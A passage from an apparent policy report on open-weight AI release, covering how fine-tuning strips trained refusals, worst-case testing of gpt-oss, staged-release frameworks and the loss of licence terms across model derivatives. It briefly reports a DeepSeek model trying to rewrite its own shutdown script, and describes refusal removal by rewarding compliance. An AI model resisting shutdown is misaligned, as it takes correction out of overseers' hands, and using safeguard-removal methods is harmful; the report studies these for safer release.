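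Part of that difference may come from the units, since one step can use many examples. At the 16 per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps amount to 4,800 examples. But the main problem is that people who invent a defence tend to test it against a few modifications with a few settings, and small changes in the settings can decide whether the defence works. Hossain and colleagues add that different papers use different tests, so readers can't compare the results.

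A sound test would need at least the following:

- Testers who did not invent the defence should try many kinds of modification, including innocent ones. Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 settings for each pairing of a model and a modification.
- They should measure general ability afterward. Some modified models answer every harmful request but have become too incompetent to be much use.
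- They need an unprotected model of the same size for comparison. Without one, nobody can tell how much ability the safeguard removed or how much came back.
- The questions must be hard to guess. On the original version of O'Brien and colleagues' biology test, always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%.
- The test should include information supplied at run time.
- The result should state the cost in money, data and expertise, because a large number of steps can be cheap.

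Even a test like this only shows that the safeguard survived what the testers tried. A developer can use the worst result when deciding whether to release a model, but can't treat it as an upper limit on the danger.

### The open problems

*Open Technical Problems* lists sixteen unsolved problems. Ten of them, in the first three rows below, concern safeguards in the weights and how to test them.

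| Area | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter huge datasets in many languages and media; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model using dangerous information it is given |
| Testing | How to build common tests; which modifications show the worst case; how to find the most revealing tests without trying everything; how to check thousands of models |
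| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct withheld parts; how to make a model split between two machines fast enough; whether chip locks or encryption are practical |
| Provenance | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to trace lineages at scale; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

The review also checked what developers had published about ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The developers of six families mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, usually in a few sentences or a paragraph. No developer mentioned training models to resist tampering, and only the developer of gpt-oss reported testing what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

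### What perfect filtering would leave

Part of this gap is institutional. Filtering training data takes little compute compared with training, and free toolkits for testing modified models already exist, so a government or a large customer could require developers to do both. They could reasonably start with subjects like weapons biology, where the evidence for filtering is best. The requirement would show buyers and regulators how long the safeguards last, though it would not make them permanent.

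Reversing a safeguard currently costs tens of dollars, which is too little to deter anyone who already has the data and the skill. Larger models, better filters or methods nobody has tried yet might raise that cost. Methods that make released weights slow to retrain look less promising than they did. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a broad class of these methods including their own, someone with enough knowledge can make retraining fast again. The proof doesn't cover defences that work in other ways.

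Even a filter that removed everything about a dangerous subject from the training data, and nothing else, would leave the structural part of the gap, because someone with the missing texts could still train the model on them or supply the information with each question. It also wouldn't affect unfiltered models that are already in circulation or that rivals release later.

For some subjects, a perfect filter may not be possible. A model that could not find software flaws, for example, would also be less useful to defenders. Roland and colleagues' modules have the same problem because they can't cleanly separate overlapping abilities.

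Where a clean separation is possible, how well the protection works depends largely on who can get the missing data. Most of the relevant viral protein sequences are public, so filtering them out of a protein model's training data does little to stop anyone able to retrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or the models. They also found that a model that had never seen a family of viruses did not become good at that family by learning about others, which gives some reason for optimism. Filtering might protect for much longer when the missing data is laboratory know-how that only a few experts could write down.

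## Setting conditions for release: worst-case tests, staged access and shared norms

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it has full control of the model and can test it, limit who uses it, or postpone or cancel the release. How developers use that control depends largely on release norms, which are shared but non-binding expectations about what a developer does before publishing weights. A careful developer first finds out what a capable person could do with the model after modifying its weights, then compares that with what people can already do without it, chooses a form of access, and publishes the evidence.

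### From the first test to the published weights

Testing a model with its refusals intact misses most of the danger. But Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. On one written test about biological threats, the finished gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

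Developers can test a model with its external filters switched off, with its refusals trained away, or after further training on the dangerous subject itself. Each test is stronger and more expensive than the one before. Only the last comes close to what a well-resourced attacker could do, and it requires expert data as well as computing power. Tse and colleagues would also give auditors full access to the weights and have developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the model's tools or the planned form of release.

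The second step is to estimate the marginal risk. Two models with equal test scores may pose different risks, because one may be easier to run or adapt. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American company considered, before releasing its Inkling models, whether their handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make a harmful ability easier to use. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind would get a simpler evaluation.

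The third step offers more choices than "open" or "closed".

| Form of access | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the model | The developer decides who counts as a defender |
| Hosted access for the public | Misuse shows up while the developer can still close accounts | Users depend on the developer and send it their data |
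| Hosted fine-tuning | Users can adapt the model, and the developer can still monitor them | Users can do more harm than with prompts alone |
| Gated download | Approved researchers can study the weights directly | Any recipient can pass the files on |
| Full release | Anyone can inspect, adapt and keep the model | The developer loses control of every copy |

Thinking Machines would move a model down this list only as the evidence allows, and it does not assume every model will reach the end. It recognises that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that each extension of access also admits more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to be quick, or defenders will be preparing for a model that others have already surpassed.

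There is also a safety argument for going beyond hosted access. According to Thinking Machines, researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. Vetted researchers could do much of that work without a public release, but someone has to choose them, and the developer has an interest in the choice.

Finally, the developer should publish its tests along with the weights, so that others can check the release decision and build their own safeguards. Full detail might help attackers, but that is a weak reason to publish nothing. Wallace and colleagues, for example, described their methods in general terms and did not release the dangerous version of the model.

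### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues' framework, from November 2026, is the most developed attempt to turn these steps into a procedure for open-weight models. It applies only to models near the frontier in some dangerous field, and it asks developers to judge four things together:

- The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including malicious users, careless modifiers and faults in the model itself.
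- The enabling capability is what the weights make possible after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned them.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, if in the meantime software makers fix the flaws the model can exploit or DNA manufacturers start screening orders.

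This reasoning leads to a lower threshold for open weights. With a hosted model, filters and account checks stop some of the misuse. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people try to misuse a model and that one in ten attempts succeeds when nothing blocks it. If the host blocks 90% of the attempts, 10 succeed, compared with 100 if the weights are public. To bring that back to 10, the developer would have to release a model weak enough that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. An open release also reaches every type of actor at once, so the developer cannot admit some and exclude others.

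The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can release the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the download platforms, so the developer stages or restricts the release. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, an outcome that a companion framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory defines as unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

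The yellow zone is the most difficult because the usual measures for a hosted model at this level (identity checks, filters and monitoring) no longer apply once the weights are released. A developer can use them to gain time before release, but the release itself becomes safer only if the model changes or society's defences improve.

The framework has no numerical thresholds. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but a developer could rate its own model yellow when a stricter developer would rate it red.

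The framework leaves loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, out of its list of risks because there was no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This omission already looks questionable. That same month, Concordia tested a DeepSeek model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Downloaded copies come without those safeguards. One test of one model isn't conclusive, but Tse and colleagues promised to revise the list in response to this kind of evidence.

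### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

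They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost 0% without harming its general abilities. For biology, they used web browsing along with public and in-house expert datasets. Because early trials showed that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

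The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at debugging procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

Cyber training on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions hardly improved the model's scores on harder, professional puzzles. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures came from managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on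 a live system would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it underestimated what they could do at worst, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss's absolute capabilities, since the training sets were small, the tools were simple and nobody tried putting the filtered biology texts back. People can keep building better tools around the same weights, so a worst-case result from August 2025 gradually goes out of date.

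Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the release by its own internal framework, against a changing standard and without external oversight. The first two points are fair. The third needs qualifying, because SecureBio took part in the testing, though OpenAI alone made the decision. Even so, few other developers have matched the study, in which OpenAI assumed a capable attacker, reported numbers and listed the study's weaknesses.

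### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains came from further training. *GLM-5.3* (Z.ai, 2026), its Hugging Face page, says the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. However, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

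Z.ai's own tests show the largest gains in exploiting flaws. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 within two hours each, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 181 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 216. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly higher than both rivals.

Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then access widened, and the weights were released last. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Concordia researcher Gabriel Wagner, who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Both endorsements come from sources close to Z.ai, since Concordia and Z.ai wrote the framework together.

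The early work with GLM models produced useful results. By the day of the announcement, Z.ai had recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. But a discovery protects people only after someone writes a fix and users install it, and two weeks is a short time for that.

It is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. The model's page lists its scores for attacking software but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or what Z.ai changed. The page shows 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's were still pending.

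OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably speed up attacks significantly. DeepLearning.AI suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. This result is reassuring about K3 but much less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for K3.

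### The evidence that norms are spreading

People who prefer norms to legislation can point to changes that support their view. If developers come to expect tests and staged access from one another, that could close much of the institutional gap before release without a new law. Norms can also adapt faster than statutes and spread across borders that limit regulators' powers.

Worst-case fine-tuning studies have spread from one company to another. Thinking Machines, for example, ran its own on Inkling and had four outside organisations test the model early. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models. It published Inkling's weights in July but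 withheld those of Inkling-Small until after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

More surprisingly, DeepSeek published a policy with conditions for future releases on 3 December 2026. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had criticised the company for releasing v3.2 without making clear whether it had done any safety testing. DeepSeek now approves hosting and open weights separately, so it may approve a model for its website but not for download.

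The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek ranks a model separately in each of these areas, so a mediocre average can't hide one dangerous skill. There are three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them after its standard safety assessment.
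- L2 models match or surpass the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They also need an analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from its ethics committee.
- L3 models match or surpass the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can release the weights only if the assessment shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and the committee approves.

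This goes well beyond a promise to be careful, but the required test seems weaker than OpenAI's. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will remove the external filters and test the model again. That shows how the model behaves as downloaded, but not what someone could later train it to do.

The decision also stays inside the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee will have at least seven members from management, product, safety, legal and other teams, with outside experts only when necessary. DeepSeek promises to keep its evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases, and to state on each model's page which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. It does not promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Chinese journalist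 Liu (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested in this way.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, is only limited evidence of shared release norms. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a plan to fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the alliance also focuses on the security of AI agents. This could increase what Tse and colleagues call societal resilience, and so make some releases safer. But sharing defensive tools doesn't commit any member to test a model or delay releasing its weights. Tech Wire Asia's list of partners includes Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and Hugging Face, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

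Developers tested gpt-oss, Inkling, Inkling-Small and GLM-5.3 and then published the weights of all four. Norms have therefore produced tests and delays, but these cases can't show whether norms would stop a release that a company badly wanted to make. Thinking Machines admits that its plan is not a complete release standard. The company has yet to specify what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should halt it, or how to measure whether society is ready.

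### When one developer does not comply

OpenAI's caution in 2025 had little visible effect on its rivals at the time. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have tested the models privately, but nobody outside the companies could check. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, the public would still have had a similar model within weeks.

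This problem also exists outside China. CFG noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The framework did not require Meta to disclose anything. One company could freely release a model that another company considered too dangerous.

A purely voluntary system is demanding because every developer able to build a model with some dangerous ability must choose to hold it back. If there are six such developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Real decisions are not independent. Developers may copy one another's restraint, but a single release also gives the others a reason to release theirs.

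DeepSeek's policy has this second effect built in. For example, a candidate that scored 78 on a hacking test would be at L3 if the best closed model scored 75 and the best open one 60, and DeepSeek would have to demonstrate a safety margin. If a new closed model then scored 85, the same weights would drop to L2. If another developer published an open model that scored 80, the weights would drop to L1 and need only the standard assessment. Competitor-based standards thus let a candidate's level fall without the candidate becoming any safer. A fixed red line at every level would prevent this, provided that the company did not move the line.

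CFG proposes a tiered system in which release conditions become stricter as models become more capable, and developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Özcan and colleagues, who also wrote the CFG report, suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. To work across companies, such a system would need common thresholds and independent checks of developers' tests. Both are possible with existing methods, so their absence is an institutional gap. Closing the coordination gap, by getting every leading developer to accept them, is much harder.

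Even partial compliance has some value. If the most capable open developer waits three months to release a model and the next one needs three months to catch up, defenders gain three months. Restraint by the leading developers helps defenders most, so the policies of Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek matter more than those of companies that trail them.

### Government review and the models already out

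Governments could provide the outside check, but the United States has so far chosen not to for open models. The pre-release review it set up in 2026 left out open-weight models, after an industry campaign about them. In mid-August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate these models. Six weeks later, Hedlin wrote that what the government should do about them had received surprisingly little attention, and urged it to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. The October Homeland Security order restricts federal purchases but doesn't require anyone to test a model before release.

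The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward. The better argument for the exclusion is that a review binding only American developers would slow them down while the strongest open models kept coming from China. That is a reason to make the review quick and to seek a matching commitment from China, but it doesn't make an untested American release any safer.

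Release norms, voluntary or binding, cannot change the terms on which GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released. If a developer decides after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only refer the problem to platforms, hosts and defenders. Worst-case testing is still worthwhile then, and because the weights are public, a government institute or university can do it without the developer's permission. Defenders could use the results to decide what to prepare for, and platforms could use them to decide which derivatives to look for first.

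## Attaching terms of use and keeping them attached

Once the weights are public, a developer's tests and access limits can do nothing more, but its licence is supposed to keep applying. The licence sets out what anyone who receives the model may do with it, including someone who gets a modified version from a stranger two years later. This works only if the terms stay visible as the model changes hands and bind the people who see them, and there are serious doubts about both conditions.

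### What the licences allow

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change, sell and pass on a model for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices.

Responsible-use licences, often called Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), grant similar freedoms but add a list of forbidden uses. The list usually has about 13 provisions, according to Seth Hays in an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Typical provisions forbid unlawful activity, discrimination, defamation and disinformation.

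Some companies write their own licences and attach an acceptable-use policy, as Meta does for Llama and Google for Gemma. These licences can also protect the company's business. Llama 2's terms barred people from using its outputs to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone who builds on the model to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

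Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted the terms on the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The fourth row below is the remainder after subtracting their other counts.

| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Company or responsible-use licence that includes an acceptable-use policy | 89 | 17.8% |
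| Gemma's terms, with a separate policy on prohibited uses | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other stated licence | 12 | 2.4% |
| No stated licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Only 106 of the 500 models, or 21.2%, come with a visible acceptable-use policy. Qwen models make up another 19.2% of the list. Alibaba has published a policy for them, but neither their licences nor their model cards (the descriptions on each model's page) mention it. People who download a Qwen model usually see only the Apache 2.0 licence.

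That licence grants broad rights and lists every condition for redistribution, and none of those conditions limits what people use the model for. Chae and colleagues conclude that a separate policy conflicts with such a licence, which will often override it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, describes a partial solution. The weights are under Apache 2.0, but the download page is gated and records each visitor's agreement to the acceptable-use policy. As with other gated models, people can download copies uploaded elsewhere without agreeing to the policy.

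The policies also differ in content. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model forbids military use, but Hays points out that it omits a common restriction on using AI in law enforcement, the courts and immigration decisions. One of Tencent's licences forbids any use that "disrespects the social ethics and moral standards" of other countries. Hays fears that this could cover an accurate account of the Cultural Revolution, and notes that any dispute would go to a Chinese court, though he cites no case in which Tencent has used the clause this way. Making terms follow a model everywhere would mean that bad terms follow it too.

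### How terms should reach derivatives

A fine-tuned model inherits the original model's abilities but not its licence. The terms are text in the repository: a licence file, a field in the page's metadata, or a paragraph in the model card. Someone who uploads a derivative creates a new repository and has to add the terms again.

Many licences require anyone who distributes a derivative of a model to pass on the original terms. Google's terms require anyone who distributes a Gemma derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement. Share-alike licences require derivatives to carry the same licence as the original. Non-commercial licences forbid selling the model, and no-derivatives licences forbid distributing modified versions.

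Following these rules takes some care. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on another subject, used models from four families and had to set out the terms for each. The terms differed even within one family. Three of its Qwen2.5 models were under Apache 2.0, while the smallest was for non-commercial research only. Anyone who merges models from two families has to satisfy both sets of terms, which may be impossible.

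*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists sequences of licences that suggest a mistake somewhere in a model's lineage, such as a non-commercial licence on the parent followed by a commercial one on the derivative, or a share-alike licence followed by a different type of licence. The paper treats these as warning signs rather than proof of a violation, because whether a sequence breaches the terms can depend on the country and the version of the licence.

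### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the largest audit so far in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face. They used tags, model cards and naming patterns to identify 1,033,781 links between a model and a direct derivative. When they checked their method against GPT-5's reading of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links the method found were correct.

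A program then searched each licence for restrictions on harmful uses. It gave points for phrases such as "must not" close to words such as "weapon" or "surveillance", for references to an acceptable-use policy, and for the names of known restrictive licences. If a repository named a standard licence but didn't include the text, the program used the standard text. The team tested it on 200 common licences that a person and GPT-5 had already labelled. The program found 81 of the 89 restrictive ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111.

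Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten derivation steps. They measured two things that are easy to confuse.

Retention is the share of descendants whose own licence information still shows a restriction. It falls by half every 1.31 steps:

Retention after *h* steps ≈ 0.5^(*h*/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The largest loss, 41 percentage points, is at the first step. These values are from a fitted curve, though it follows the data closely.

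Auditability is the share of descendants for which public evidence shows whether restrictions apply. A descendant is not auditable if it has no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors has none, or if it merges models with conflicting terms and nothing shows how its maker resolved the conflict.

A model can pass one test and fail the other. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result MIT, the restriction is no longer visible, but the study can still count the model as auditable because all the licences can be read. If someone copies Llama's terms faithfully but merges in a second model that has no licence, the restriction is still visible, but the model doesn't count as auditable. A high share of auditable models therefore doesn't mean that people are obeying the terms.

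The auditable share was 0.38 after one step, 0.26 after six and 0.09 after seven. The paper defines the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the share is 0.20 or less, so the horizon here is the seventh step.

The seven-step horizon is a misleading summary because 62% of models already fail the audit after a single step. If the threshold were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the horizon would be one step. The share of models that pass then recovers to more than half at some points between the second and fourth steps, probably because people prefer to build on models with decent documentation, so poorly documented ones have few descendants. Most derivatives are within the first few steps, so better records there would help far more people than extending the horizon from seven steps to ten.

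Conflicting terms in merges explain little of the loss of restrictions, and missing information is a much bigger problem. Among 3,304 merged models with at least one restrictive parent, 6.6% took a permissive licence when the parents' terms were mixed, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restrictive.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Xu and colleagues argue that openness itself doesn't cause the collapse, because ordinary open-source software doesn't show the same pattern. They studied PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, where each package lists the other packages it needs in a form that programs can read. They scored each licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the strictest share-alike terms. Starting from packages that scored 1, the average fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.30 and 0.42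 through the fifth.

This comparison is weak for several reasons. On Hugging Face the study measures whether restrictions are visible and whether an auditor could reach a conclusion, but on PyPI it measures how strict the licences are. It also leaves out PyPI packages with no identifiable licence, even though missing licences are the main cause of failure on Hugging Face. And while a derivative model is made from its parent's weights, a package can depend on another without containing any of its code, so a different licence further down the dependency chain may be proper.

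The figures also don't show that software licences survive the first step, which matters most, better than licences on Hugging Face do. The PyPI score falls by 47% at that step and retention on Hugging Face falls by about 41%, though the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

There is better evidence that software developers keep more complete records. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models on Hugging Face and applications on GitHub, all labelled with common permissive licences, included the full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the models did, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Even this comparison favours GitHub, because the team identified an application's licence from its files, whereas a model needed only a label to be included. But they also cite earlier research that found incomplete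 licence information for only 13.4% of PyPI packages. This is probably because software developers have long had conventions and tools for recording licences, while most people who share models have not.

### Whether better platform rules would help

Xu and colleagues also simulated what would happen if Hugging Face required licence information. Under an inheritance rule, a model with no licence information takes on the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, such a model inherits terms if it can, and otherwise the platform treats it as restricted.

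The table shows the average horizon, in derivation steps, over 500 runs. "Enforcement" means the share of models without licence information that the rule reaches.

| Enforcement | Inheritance rule | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Having models inherit their ancestors' terms of use has no effect at enforcement rates up to about 50%, partly because some models have no ancestor with stated terms. Such a model can spoil the audits of all its descendants. Requiring every model to declare its terms fixes this problem and brings the horizon forward.

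The averages for 75% enforcement are unreliable because individual runs ranged from 7 or 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the rule happened to reach. Both rules work at full enforcement, so the choice between them matters mainly when enforcement is partial.

Mandatory declaration also does well partly by definition, because a default of "restricted" gives the auditor an answer even when nobody knows what terms the original developer intended. That answer may be wrong, since some developers would have been happy with any use. A platform could avoid much of this mislabelling by asking uploaders to choose and applying the default only to old repositories whose owners never reply.

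The paper repeatedly calls the limit on disclosure "structural", meaning that weights pass on abilities but not terms, and that many lineages of derivatives have no terms to inherit. That is a fair description of how Hugging Face works now, but it doesn't make the loss unavoidable. In the paper's own simulation, changing the platform's rules nearly eliminates the problem, so by this report's test most of the gap is institutional.

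Near-full enforcement may also be easier than the paper suggests. The paper questions whether anyone could achieve it across more than two million repositories with such varied documentation, and that doubt seems right for old repositories. For new ones, the platform controls the upload page and could refuse any model whose licence field is empty. It could also show the parent's terms on the page of every derivative whose parent it knows, which would require nothing from uploaders. The team found over a million links between parents and derivatives from public records alone.

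Some of the gap would remain because an uploader can lie about the parent model or choose a false licence. Catching this requires recognising a model from its weights or behaviour, and the methods for doing that are still imperfect.

### What the other audits found

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compares licences across 320,065 links between parent and derivative. The licences differed in 15% of cases, and the changes tended to be toward looser terms. Gemma's licence, for example, was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's restrictions on use.

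This 15% is compatible with the much higher 41% first-step loss on Xu and colleagues' curve. The 15% covers links of every kind, and most parents have no restriction to lose because over 60% of the licences that models report are permissive. Xu and colleagues' curve covers only lineages that began with a restriction, and missing licences count as losses.

Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated. Someone who relies on the card of a popular fine-tune may therefore learn little about the original model, let alone its terms.

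Licence terms can also be lost between a dataset and a model trained on it, or between a model and an application that uses it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no stated licence. Among chains with a licence at every stage, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. No other type of licence that imposes obligations survived more than 7% of the time.

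Only 4.2% of licences written specially for AI, including RAILs and Llama's, carried over at the last step, from model to application, and permissive licences replaced 77.9% of them. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and stated a licence did not keep that type of licence.

The 4.2% figure is good evidence that users lose notice of a model's terms, but weaker evidence that developers break licences. An application's licence often covers only the developer's own code, and the application may download the model separately when it runs. In that case, an MIT label on the code doesn't cancel the model's terms, but the person who installs the application still sees only the MIT label. The sample also covers mainly popular models, and only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face whose developers declare their training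 data.

Even the light duties in permissive licences often go unmet. The *Permissive-Washing* audit found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the full licence text. When a model did have the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Copying a notice takes a minute, so this counts against the idea that people drop terms only when they find them burdensome.

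All four audits find that terms and notices get lost as people reuse models, and the two that track licence changes find a drift toward permissive licences. The audits aren't fully independent, since all rely on what people enter on Hugging Face and one research group produced two of them. None of them establishes why this happens. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of lawsuits. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers fall back on permissive labels because those are the ones they know how to use. Some people probably accept whatever their upload tool fills in.

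None of this cancels the original terms. Someone who sells a derivative of a non-commercial model may still be breaking the licence, even if several people before them failed to mention it. But even a careful company can't comply with terms it has no way of finding, and the missing terms give careless companies an excuse for not complying.

### Whether visible terms bind anyone

Even if every derivative carried the right terms, the developer would still need a legal claim against someone who ignored them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine the possible claims under American law and find problems with nearly all of them.

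Software licences usually rest on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission on conditions, so someone who breaks them can lose it. Because copyright applies to everyone, this works even against people who never dealt with the developer. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, copying them requires no permission under copyright law, so the developer can't enforce the terms by withdrawing it.

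Henderson and Lemley think that weights probably don't qualify for copyright. American copyright requires a human author, and an automatic process sets the billions of numbers in a model. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but those choices may be too remote from the result to make the developer its author. The US Copyright Office has similarly found that writing a prompt usually doesn't make someone the author of the image it produces. Copyright also excludes purely functional things, such as methods of operation, and weights may be purely functional.

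The best counterargument is that courts protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas weights aren't a translation of anything. Developers could also claim copyright in the training data as a collection, but they seldom own the contents, and gathering everything available on the internet may not be creative enough to qualify. Copyright may well protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace that software. These arguments are persuasive but remain predictions. Chae and colleagues also doubt that copyright covers weights, and say there is no settled precedent.

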